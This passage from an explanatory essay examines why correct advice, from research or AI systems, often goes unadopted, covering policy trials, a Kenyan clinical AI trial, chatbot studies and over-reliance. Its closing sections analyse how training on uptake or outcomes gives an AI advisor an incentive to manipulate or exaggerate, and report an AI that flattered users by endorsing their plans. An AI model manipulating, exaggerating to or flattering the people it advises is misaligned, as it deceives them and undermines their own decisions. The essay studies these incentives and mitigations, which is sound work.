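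The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. It also applies to mayors who attended; the average rise among everyone invited was about 4 points. Mayors and tax officials held more accurate beliefs about the letters more than a year later, which suggests that they had absorbed the research. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well.

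The Brazilian and American studies asked different questions, so their findings need not conflict. Hjort and colleagues varied whether mayors heard about the research, but no mayors in their study heard about a weaker result. DellaVigna and colleagues looked at whether better results led to more adoption among cities that had all received their own results, so they had no uninformed cities for comparison.

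The Brazilian and American settings also differed. Brazilian mayors faced language barriers and had little experience finding academic research, so many had something to learn. They were also heads of government about to begin a four-year term and could tell a finance department to send a letter, while American staff often needed someone else to make the letter a priority. This difference in authority may be part of the explanation, although American trials with a department head on the team were not clearly more likely to end in adoption.

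Brazil also shows signs of inertia. Even with the 10-point rise, more than half of the municipalities whose mayors attended were probably still not sending reminders. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the session led about 42% of municipalities that already sent a letter to use the recommended content, but only 3% of the others to start sending one. The first figure has a standard error of 21 points, and a different model fits the data about as well, so this evidence is only suggestive.

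### How officials read evidence

Officials who have heard about a finding may still misjudge it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 officials, aid-agency staff and researchers, mostly recruited at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Participants estimated how likely each possible effect of a hypothetical school programme was. They then saw new results, which the experimenters had randomly set to be better or worse than each person expected, and gave their estimates again.

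People revised their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to how uncertain the results were, though this finding was less robust. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after seeing six studies, a typical participant would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too confident, with a range of plausible effects about a third too narrow.

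These errors are modest and may not be general, since Hjort and colleagues found no such bias towards good news among Brazilian officials. When Vivalt and Coville asked participants to divide real money between programmes, wide margins of error cut the share they gave to cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, so they did account for uncertainty when money was at stake. Policymakers also began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. Differences in prior beliefs may therefore matter more than differences in how people learn.

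Officials can also accept a number without knowing how to use it. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees to state the most their department should pay for each of six hypothetical programmes. They varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed an outcome people ultimately care about or only an intermediate one. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 employees from 22 agencies took part in 2021.

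The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, so doubling a programme's impact raised the value they placed on it by only about 26% (2^0.33 ≈ 1.26). Showing them two programmes side by side raised the elasticity to 0.59. A calculator that converted the total cost into an annual cost per person raised it to 0.53, although it gave them no new facts.

Toma and Bell describe the official's judgement with a formula:

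value of programme = w × [λm + (1 − λ)p] + (1 − w)x.

Here m is the programme's impact, p is the impact the official assumed beforehand, and x is everything else the official cares about, such as political appeal. The weight w measures how much impact matters to the official, and λ measures how well the official takes in information about it. Officials may respond weakly to impact because they are confused about it (low λ) or because they give it low priority (low w). The aids changed valuations without changing the facts, so at least some of the weak response came from confusion.

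In the most recent experiment, run in November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos showed 1,713 American local officials pairs of hypothetical programmes with randomly varied descriptions (*What policymakers want*, 2026). Only 0.7% of the people they contacted responded, so the sample may be unusual. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with none. How the effect had been measured made little difference. Officials were 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme backed by a randomised experiment than one backed by a focus group, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

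The wording of results influenced officials more than the method behind them. They were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when the description gave a percentage change instead of percentage points or standard deviations. For example, a fall in the eviction rate from 6% to 4.5% can truthfully be called a drop of 1.5 percentage points or of 25%, so an advisor can win support by choosing the more impressive figure.

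Officials' answers in these surveys are a poor guide to what their cities do. In the survey, effect size had the strongest influence on recommendations, and being able to build on existing processes added only 5.4 points. In the 73 city trials, effect size predicted little about adoption, while having an existing letter made a difference of 55 points. The two measures of "existing" are not quite the same, but the gap is probably this large because recommending a programme in a survey commits nobody to running it.

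### What persuasion can reach

The remedy for non-adoption depends on its cause. Officials who do not know about a finding need someone to tell them. Those who doubt or misread it need a better explanation, such as a side-by-side comparison. A dishonest advisor could also persuade doubters by exaggerating the effect or leaving out its uncertainty.

Persuasion of either kind doesn't help when officials already agree. The American staff had helped write the letters and had often seen them work, and more enthusiasm would not have put the letters on anyone's schedule. An advisor could try to persuade a manager to assign someone to the job, but that is a new recommendation to a different person, who would also have to act on it. It would probably help more to test changes to letters that the city already sends, or to decide before the trial begins who will send a new one.

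An organisation's actions after a trial often show why it didn't adopt the tested policy. A department that went back to its old wording may have doubted the result or disliked the new letter. If a department sent no letter at all, a better argument for the new wording is unlikely to help.

### When voters have other priorities

An elected official can also believe a finding and still have good reason to reject the policy. A trial measures a few outcomes, and voters may care more about others. A letter that threatens audits might bring in more tax, but a council might still decide that it is wrong to frighten poor households over small debts. The council would accept the evidence but give more weight to x in Toma and Bell's formula.

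Spohn and colleagues found that officials were 8.9 points more likely to recommend a programme under favourable political conditions, such as a supportive council, than under unfavourable ones. Weighing these conditions is part of what voters elect people to do, though a researcher might see it as politics getting in the way of evidence. Research offers little help with this side of the decision. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to analyse nearly 16,000 policy research documents, and fewer than 12% mentioned political context.

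This objection does not excuse the American cities. They had dealt with most legal and political concerns before the trials began, and there is little sign that anyone later considered the new letters and rejected them. There is also little sign of electoral pressure in Brazil, where mayors who could not run again were about as likely as others to attend the session and adopt the reminders, although the study was too small to detect modest differences. But both studies tested cheap and mostly uncontroversial messages, so they provide little evidence of how often voters' priorities determine whether a rent subsidy or a new tax is adopted.

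The objection also applies only to priorities. A mayor may refuse to send reminder letters because residents hate them, but it would be wrong to tell residents that the letters do not work. If the mayor gives the real reason, voters can judge the decision at the next election. An advisor who treats the refusal as an adoption gap and manipulates the mayor into sending the letters takes the decision away from the voters as well as the mayor.

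## Where correct AI advice is lost

To use a guideline, a doctor has to know that it exists, remember what is in it and decide whether it fits the patient. A large language model can read a patient's notes and comment on that patient during the consultation. If doctors failed to follow correct advice mainly because it was hard to find or too general, such a model should close much of the gap.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

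Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an AI decision support tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The participants were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and in much of Kenya have no senior colleague to ask. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of 103 officers to work with the tool, which was built into the record-keeping software that both groups used. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

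GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked clinical officers' notes in the background without being asked and showed a coloured signal: green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart condition that she thinks she would otherwise have missed.

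Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The adoption gap is therefore about 15 percentage points if partial adherence counts as adoption, and 72 if it does not.

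The reviewers judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified. Officers refused the advice in only 232 of the 1,000 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from officers who followed some or all of it. Few of those are likely to be cases of full adherence, because so little of the advice was bad. Most of the loss probably came from officers who did some of what the tool recommended but left out something that mattered.

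False alarms seem to explain less of this gap than they did with older rule-based alerts, where reviewers found about half of doctors' overrides appropriate. But safe and appropriate advice can still be of little use. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, and an officer in a hurry might reasonably skip a correct but minor point, though a red alert was supposed to signal a serious problem.

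The 71.6% may also be too harsh. The reviewers had the tool's advice in front of them when they judged the officers, and a well-written recommendation may have made any departure from it look careless. They had not examined the patients either. The counts don't distinguish an officer who disagreed with the advice from one who lacked the time, the test or the drug to carry it out. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to get officers to use the tool. (An earlier rollout at the same clinics came with coaching, which a later section covers.)

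### Why better notes need not mean better health

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool. The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction to a slight increase.

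Treatment failures were more common with the tool in the raw percentages but less common in the adjusted ratio, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic had 585 trial patients without the tool and 90 with it, and another had 24 without and 329 with. If failures were more common at clinics where more patients had the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide. It is the source of the "23% decrease" in treatment failures that NPR reported, though chance could still account for that decrease.

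The tool had a much clearer effect on the records. The panel graded 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool.

Better notes may partly reflect better writing. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the panel was sometimes grading text that the tool had produced. Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the specific actions they examined. Officers gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it. Writing down a risk can also improve a record without helping the patient if nobody tests for it. Of the patients they classified as at risk of diabetes, officers tested 5.1% with the tool and 5.8% without it.

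Most patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. In the group without the tool, 98% had no treatment failure, so even perfect advice, perfectly followed, could have helped only 2 patients in 100 on this measure. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that when many illnesses clear up by themselves, much better reasoning may produce only small changes in health. The patients who did need treatment had to buy the drugs and take them. For a condition like high blood pressure, the benefit of treatment is preventing a stroke years later, which a 14-day study cannot detect.

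The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, another investigator, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The clinics already ran regular audits and gave their staff feedback, so the tool might help more at clinics with lower standards.

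### What the public does with a chatbot

Members of the public have no clinical training to judge a chatbot's advice, and they have to decide what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to act as the patient. In one scenario, a student at the cinema gets a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

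The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, and mostly relied on web searches and their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, to see how well the models did without a user.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
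|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Users of all three models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. On average, the rate fell from 94.9% for the models alone to about 69% for the models in conversation, and to about 34% at most for the users' answers. More than a quarter of the original rate was lost before users had anything correct to act on, and at least half of the remainder was lost afterwards. Some users must have already known a relevant condition, so the share who learned it from the chatbot was probably even lower.

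Part of the early loss came from users giving incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In nine of those 16, the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

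Later on, correct suggestions came mixed with wrong ones. The average conversation contained 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have been right 34.0% of the time, so users were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. They also listed fewer conditions than they had seen, so the number of correct conditions fell from about 0.75 per conversation (2.21 × 0.340) to about 0.51 per answer (1.33 × 0.387).

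These users had a short list that was two-thirds wrong and little to help them tell which items were right, so it would be unfair to say they ignored correct advice. A more insistent chatbot might have persuaded them to accept more of the list, including more of the errors.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of listing a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and about 43% of all answers to that question were right. There was less room for correct advice to be lost on this question, because the models chose the best course of action only 56.3% of the time even when given the full scenario.

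The participants were healthy people working from a written description. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a description can convey and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened or confused. The data also date from August to October 2024, and current models are far more capable than those tested.

More medical knowledge might not have helped, because these models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the facts. Asking better questions might have helped. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred a health chatbot that spent several turns asking clarifying questions over one that answered straight away. All 10 answered at least some of its questions, which suggests that people will supply missing details if asked. Software built to assess symptoms may already do better.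 In a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Xi (2026) on the medical news site *2 Minute Medicine*, patients were less uncertain and used health care more appropriately after an AI symptom assessment.

Tests without human users can't show whether newer models have closed the gap. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made some major safety errors. The comparison measured how much correct advice is available, but not how much of it people use. Having an AI model play the patient is no substitute for testing with real people. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

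### Convincing advisors and unchanged decisions

If people fail to act on AI advice because they distrust it, advisors they find more convincing should change more decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) tested this with a real £97 lottery. Participants chose how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Everyone knew which kind of advisor they had been promised.

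People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each scale. The AI wrote about eight times as many words, and was more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation. But people who talked to the AI gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who had no advice. None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant. Each average had a margin of error of about £4, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

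The advice itself may explain the result, since advice that mostly agrees with someone's plan is easy to like and gives them little reason to change it. When the advisors suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. But when asked directly how to split the money, outside any conversation, the model gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it accommodated participants' views. It endorsed what they were doing in 87% of conversations, while human advisors did so in 47%.

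There was no correct donation, so this experiment measured influence, not an adoption gap. It does show that ratings of an advisor can poorly predict what people do afterwards. Ratings may also be a poor guide to manipulation, since participants who found their advisor more agreeable and reassuring also thought it less manipulative, whether the advisor was a person or an AI.

### Aversion and appreciation

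Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people are biased against advice from machines. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, on questions such as how well business students would perform. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

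*Algorithm appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, found the opposite. People estimating something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, moved further towards a piece of advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly in people who had seen the model make errors, whereas most of Logg and colleagues' participants had no feedback on its accuracy. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

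In recent studies of health advice, whether the advice was attributed to an AI or a human made little difference to how people responded to it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* presented advice as coming from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The stated source explained about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it. The same may be true of doctors. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist.

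Outside experiments, people may still be somewhat more cautious with chatbots than with other sources. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of those 63 had followed the advice, a lower share than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The survey did not establish whether the advice was right, so the caution may have been sensible.

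Experts seem to reject good advice more readily than less experienced people. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI system's diagnosis. When the two differed, residents switched to the AI's diagnosis more than 79% of the time, and professors did so 66% of the time. Across all clinicians, the final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of cases where they accepted the AI's recommendation, but in only 31.7% of cases where they rejected it. Professors did somewhat better when they rejected it, but were still correct only 42.3% of the time.

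### Over-reliance

The opposite failure is following AI advice when it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately.

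The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest, when the correct answer was 50 for both. Following the labels probably kept them from seeing evidence that the labels were wrong. The average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. In the other group they left about 13 untreated on average, and their estimates for that group were almost exactly right.

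At first, these physicians had only the label to judge by, so trusting it was reasonable. When clinicians can bring their own knowledge to a case, AI advice usually corrects more errors than it causes. In the ear study, clinicians corrected 384 diagnoses and changed 46 from right to wrong. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians' most common error fell from 88 cases to 21 with an AI model's help, while 33 of their 800 readings went from right to wrong.

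Raising adherence across the board affects both numbers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to calculate by how much. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

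The advice mattered most when one side was right and the other wrong, which happened in 219 of the 736 answers.

| | AI right, physician wrong at first | AI wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 171 | 48 |
| Physician's final answer right | 110 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 61 | 17 |

The 61 cases are correct advice that the physicians did not use, and the 17 are the cost of over-reliance. Now suppose that some change to the system made physicians follow it every time. They would get all 171 cases in the first column right and all 48 in the second column wrong. The physician and the AI had both been right from the start in another 473 cases, so overall accuracy would be

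(473 + 171) ÷ 736 = 87.5%.

That is about 5 points better than the physicians managed when they used their own judgement. If they had instead accepted all the right advice and resisted all the wrong advice, accuracy would have been

(473 + 171 + 48) ÷ 736 = 94.0%.

People would therefore gain more than twice as much from learning to tell good advice from bad as from always following the advice. Always following it helps 171 times for every 48 times it can hurt, so it does more good than harm only if following wrong advice is less than about 3.6 times as harmful (171 ÷ 48) as missing right advice. In an exam every question counts the same, but in medicine the harms can be very unequal. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that advice that understates an emergency can delay life-saving treatment, while advice that overstates one mainly uses up health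 care.

The break-even point depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right in half of these disagreements, obedience would do net harm if following wrong advice was worse than missing right advice. If it were right in 95% of them, following wrong advice would have to be more than 19 times as harmful as missing right advice. The case for raising adherence is therefore stronger for more capable systems, provided their remaining errors are not the most dangerous ones.

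Showing physicians the AI's sources let them check its recommendations, but this only partly solved the problem in this study. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But Chanda and colleagues found that apparent support made physicians more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

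| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's answer when it was right | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Abandoned a right answer when the AI was wrong | 65.2% | 8.0% |

The bottom row is based on only 48 cases. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer persuasive. Still, a citation that only looks relevant can evidently mislead an expert who is free to read it. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* that doctors do even worse against an AI that is trying to mislead them.

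Recipients need to know when to trust a system as well as how much. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study with 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve people's decisions. Showing its performance on similar past cases did improve them, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. An overall figure such as 87.5% is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone identify the one in eight where the advice is wrong.

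## Why rewarding outcomes can favour manipulation

Suppose that an AI system advises a large number of patients. A share q of its advice is correct, patients follow a share a of it, and each patient who follows correct advice gains a benefit V. If patients are no more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice, the expected benefit per piece of advice is

q × a × V.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and patients follow 20% of its recommendations. If V is the benefit of following a correct recommendation, the expected benefit is 0.95 × 0.20 × V = 0.19V. Perfect accuracy would raise this to 0.20V, a gain of 0.01V. Increasing adherence to 60% without improving the advice would raise the expected benefit to 0.57V, a gain of 0.38V, which is 38 times as large.

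Perfect adherence would add q(1 − a)V, and perfect accuracy would add (1 − q)aV. The first gain is larger whenever q is greater than a. So as AI systems become more accurate, more of the remaining benefit depends on whether people follow their advice.

The formula leaves out the harm that wrong advice does when people follow it. If that harm is H, the expected benefit becomes

a × [qV − (1 − q)H].

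With the same numbers, raising adherence to 60% still beats perfect accuracy as long as H is less than about 12 times V. V also has to be the benefit compared with what the patient would have done anyway, since someone who was already going to take the drug gains nothing from the advice. The formula ignores the resources each improvement requires. Most importantly here, a does not distinguish honest explanation from manipulation.

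The formula also treats the recommendation as fixed, but an advisor who expects people to follow only some of it may do better to recommend something else. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows a recommended policy with probability θ and otherwise does what they usually do. They show that the policy that is best under perfect adherence can perform far worse than usual practice if people deviate even rarely. For example, a drug that works only when taken every day may be a poor choice for someone who will skip doses. They also describe a study by Sun and colleagues at Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm told workers which box to use. Changing the recommendation for orders where workers seemed likely to override it cut non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Some of the overrides had been sensible, because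 the algorithm did not account for items that fold.

### Three training signals

Training strengthens different behaviour depending on what the developer rewards. For the blood pressure advisor introduced earlier, the developer could base the reward on a panel's grade for the advice, on observed uptake (whether patients follow it), or on the patients' later blood pressure. With the same 95% accuracy and 20% adherence, the rewards change as follows.

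| Training signal | Reward | Gain from perfect accuracy | Gain from raising adherence to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded quality of the advice | q | 0.05 | 0 |
| Observed uptake | a | 0 | 0.40 |
| Downstream result | qaV | 0.01V | 0.38V |

Uptake is the worst of these signals. It rewards persuading a patient to follow wrong advice as much as right advice. It also rewards recommending whatever the patient already planned to do, which produces high adherence without benefiting the patient.

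Rewarding the downstream result avoids both problems, at least in principle. The system gets no reward for talking people into useless treatment, and loses reward if the treatment raises their blood pressure. Any manipulation it learned would therefore tend to push people towards things that lower blood pressure. This makes the manipulation less dangerous but harder to notice, because the results look good.

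Grading the advice gives the system no reason to influence the patient but may give it a reason to influence the graders, for instance by sounding more certain than the evidence allows. If patients do the grading, the system may therefore have a reason to influence them after all. Grading also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Sound advice that no patient can understand gets full marks unless the graders also consider clarity, so a developer who relies on grades may end up with an accurate system that helps very few people.

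### Paths through the recipient's beliefs

A causal influence diagram is a way to check for such incentives before training. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams with one node for the system's decision, one or more for its reward, and others for whatever lies between. Arrows show what affects what. The three versions of the blood pressure advisor look like this:

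- Graded quality: advice → panel's rating → reward
- Observed uptake: advice → patient's beliefs → patient's action → reward
- Downstream result: advice → patient's beliefs → patient's action → blood pressure → reward

Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if influencing it is a means of getting reward. The system has this incentive over a patient's beliefs if, under every optimal policy, the expected reward would change if those beliefs alone responded as though the system had given different advice. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through beliefs, to the reward. The second and third diagrams have such a path, but the first does not.

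If the diagram has no path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. A path makes the incentive possible, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. Nor can the diagram distinguish manipulation from honest explanation, since both work by changing what the patient believes. The result also depends on the diagram being accurate. If members of the panel ask patients how they felt about the advice before grading it, the first diagram is missing an arrow, and the incentive returns.

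Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It can get more clicks by finding posts that suit the user, but also by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user's clicks easier to predict. Their remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. Changing those opinions then earns no reward, but finding posts the user would like still does. The remedy works only if the predictions reflect the user's original opinions. Training the model on people whose opinions earlier posts had shifted would restore part of the incentive to manipulate.

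### Removing the gain, and what it costs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this remedy. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what they want it to be and deliberate influence could easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective rewards the system only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this reward, the designers choose a default action and estimate what state the delicate part would have been in under it. They then work out what the system's real action would have earned with the delicate part in that state.

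In their simplest demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, the calculation assumes that the person is still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

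Suppose patients' beliefs are the delicate part and the default is a plain statement of the recommendation, which 20% of patients follow. Persuading another 40% of patients would no longer increase the reward. More accurate advice would still increase it, as would help that doesn't work by changing beliefs, such as booking a test or finding a cheaper drug.

The main drawback is that the method removes the reward for honest explanation as well as for manipulation. Because it holds people's beliefs at what they would have been under the default, the system gets no credit for explaining the reasons better than the default does. A developer could choose a clearer default, but would then have to decide in advance what makes a good explanation, which training was partly meant to determine.

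The calculation also requires knowing what patients would have believed if they had heard something else. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone cannot determine this once effects extend over more than one step. Designers then have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions. Simulated patients matched real ones poorly in Bean and colleagues' chatbot study, which is a reason to be wary of relying on simulations.

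An advisor can also change people's beliefs as a side effect, such as by frightening patients, without any reward for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations.

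### Why a well-meaning advisor may exaggerate

An advisor can have a reason to mislead even if it wants nothing except for the recipient to end up with the truth. People usually combine advice with what they already thought, roughly according to

final belief = (1 − w) × starting belief + w × report,

where w is the weight they give the advice. Suppose the true value is 10, the recipient starts at 4 and gives the advice half the weight. An honest report of 10 leaves them at 7. To bring them to 10, the advisor has to report 16, since 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10.

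Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, derive the general rule. If the advisor is the only source, the best report is

starting belief + (target − starting belief) ÷ w.

The less the recipient trusts the advisor, the larger the exaggeration has to be. The Brazilian officials in Hjort and colleagues' study gave new research a weight of about 0.32. To bring an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations down to a true figure of 0.1, an advisor would have to report about −0.54, and so claim that a helpful programme did serious harm.

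A second source makes this worse. Suppose the recipient also asks a chatbot, which answers 7, and gives equal weight to the chatbot, the advisor and their own starting belief. The advisor then has to report 19 to bring the recipient to 10. If the recipient consults the chatbot only half the time and the advisor can't tell when, no single report brings them to 10 in both cases. The best report, about 16.9, leaves the recipient at about 10.5 without the chatbot and 9.3 with it.

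Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version of this with 69 people, who forecast things like the number of applications to a city grant programme. In some rounds, they shifted the main advisor's recommendation to cancel out the error in a second AI's recommendation. On average, participants' final forecasts were more accurate with the shifted advice than with unadjusted advice. So distorting advice can give people more accurate beliefs, at least when they don't know about the distortion, and training that rewards accurate final beliefs would reinforce it.

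A penalty for exaggerating reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it as long as the reward still depends on the recipient's final belief. In the example with a true value of 10, suppose the reward falls with the square of the error in that belief and with the square of the exaggeration, which is weighted a quarter as heavily. The report that maximises the reward then drops from 16 to 13. Making the penalty nine times as heavy lowers it to 10.6.

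All of this assumes the advisor knows the true value. If the advisor's 10 is only an estimate, and the recipient's 4 reflects something the advisor hasn't seen, then 7 may be the best answer. Reporting 16 would discard what the recipient knows. A patient who halves a doctor's estimate of how well a drug will work may remember that a similar drug worked poorly last time.

### When recipients expect exaggeration

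Liu and Sinchaisri's recipients take each report at face value, though they do not give it full weight. Real recipients may learn that the advisor exaggerates. If the recipient in the example works out that a report of 16 means 10, but still gives the corrected figure only half the weight, they end up back at 7. The advisor now has to report 28 to bring them to 10. If the recipient learns to correct for that too, the advisor has to report 52. Exaggeration by other advisors also reduces an honest advisor's influence. A recipient who expects the first round of exaggeration reads an honest report of 10 as 7 and ends up at 5.5.

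Recipients rarely all learn at the same speed. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) analyse an advisor whose audience includes some people who see through inflated language and some who take it literally. In their model, for example, a financial analyst who wants investors to overvalue a stock inflates the report until the average response is exactly what the analyst wants, even though the investors who see through the inflation work out the truth.

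Suppose the stock is worth 10, the analyst wants an average valuation of 12, and half the investors are credulous. The analyst reports 14. The credulous half believe 14, the rest infer 10, and the average is 12. If only one investor in ten is credulous, the analyst has to report 30 to get the same average. Wider scepticism therefore protects the sceptics but leaves the remaining believers much worse off. The result depends on the analyst being able to claim any value, however high, so it exaggerates the effect where wild claims are easy to spot. But the same thing could happen with an AI advisor used by millions of people, if some discount its warnings and others take them literally.

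### When honesty is enough

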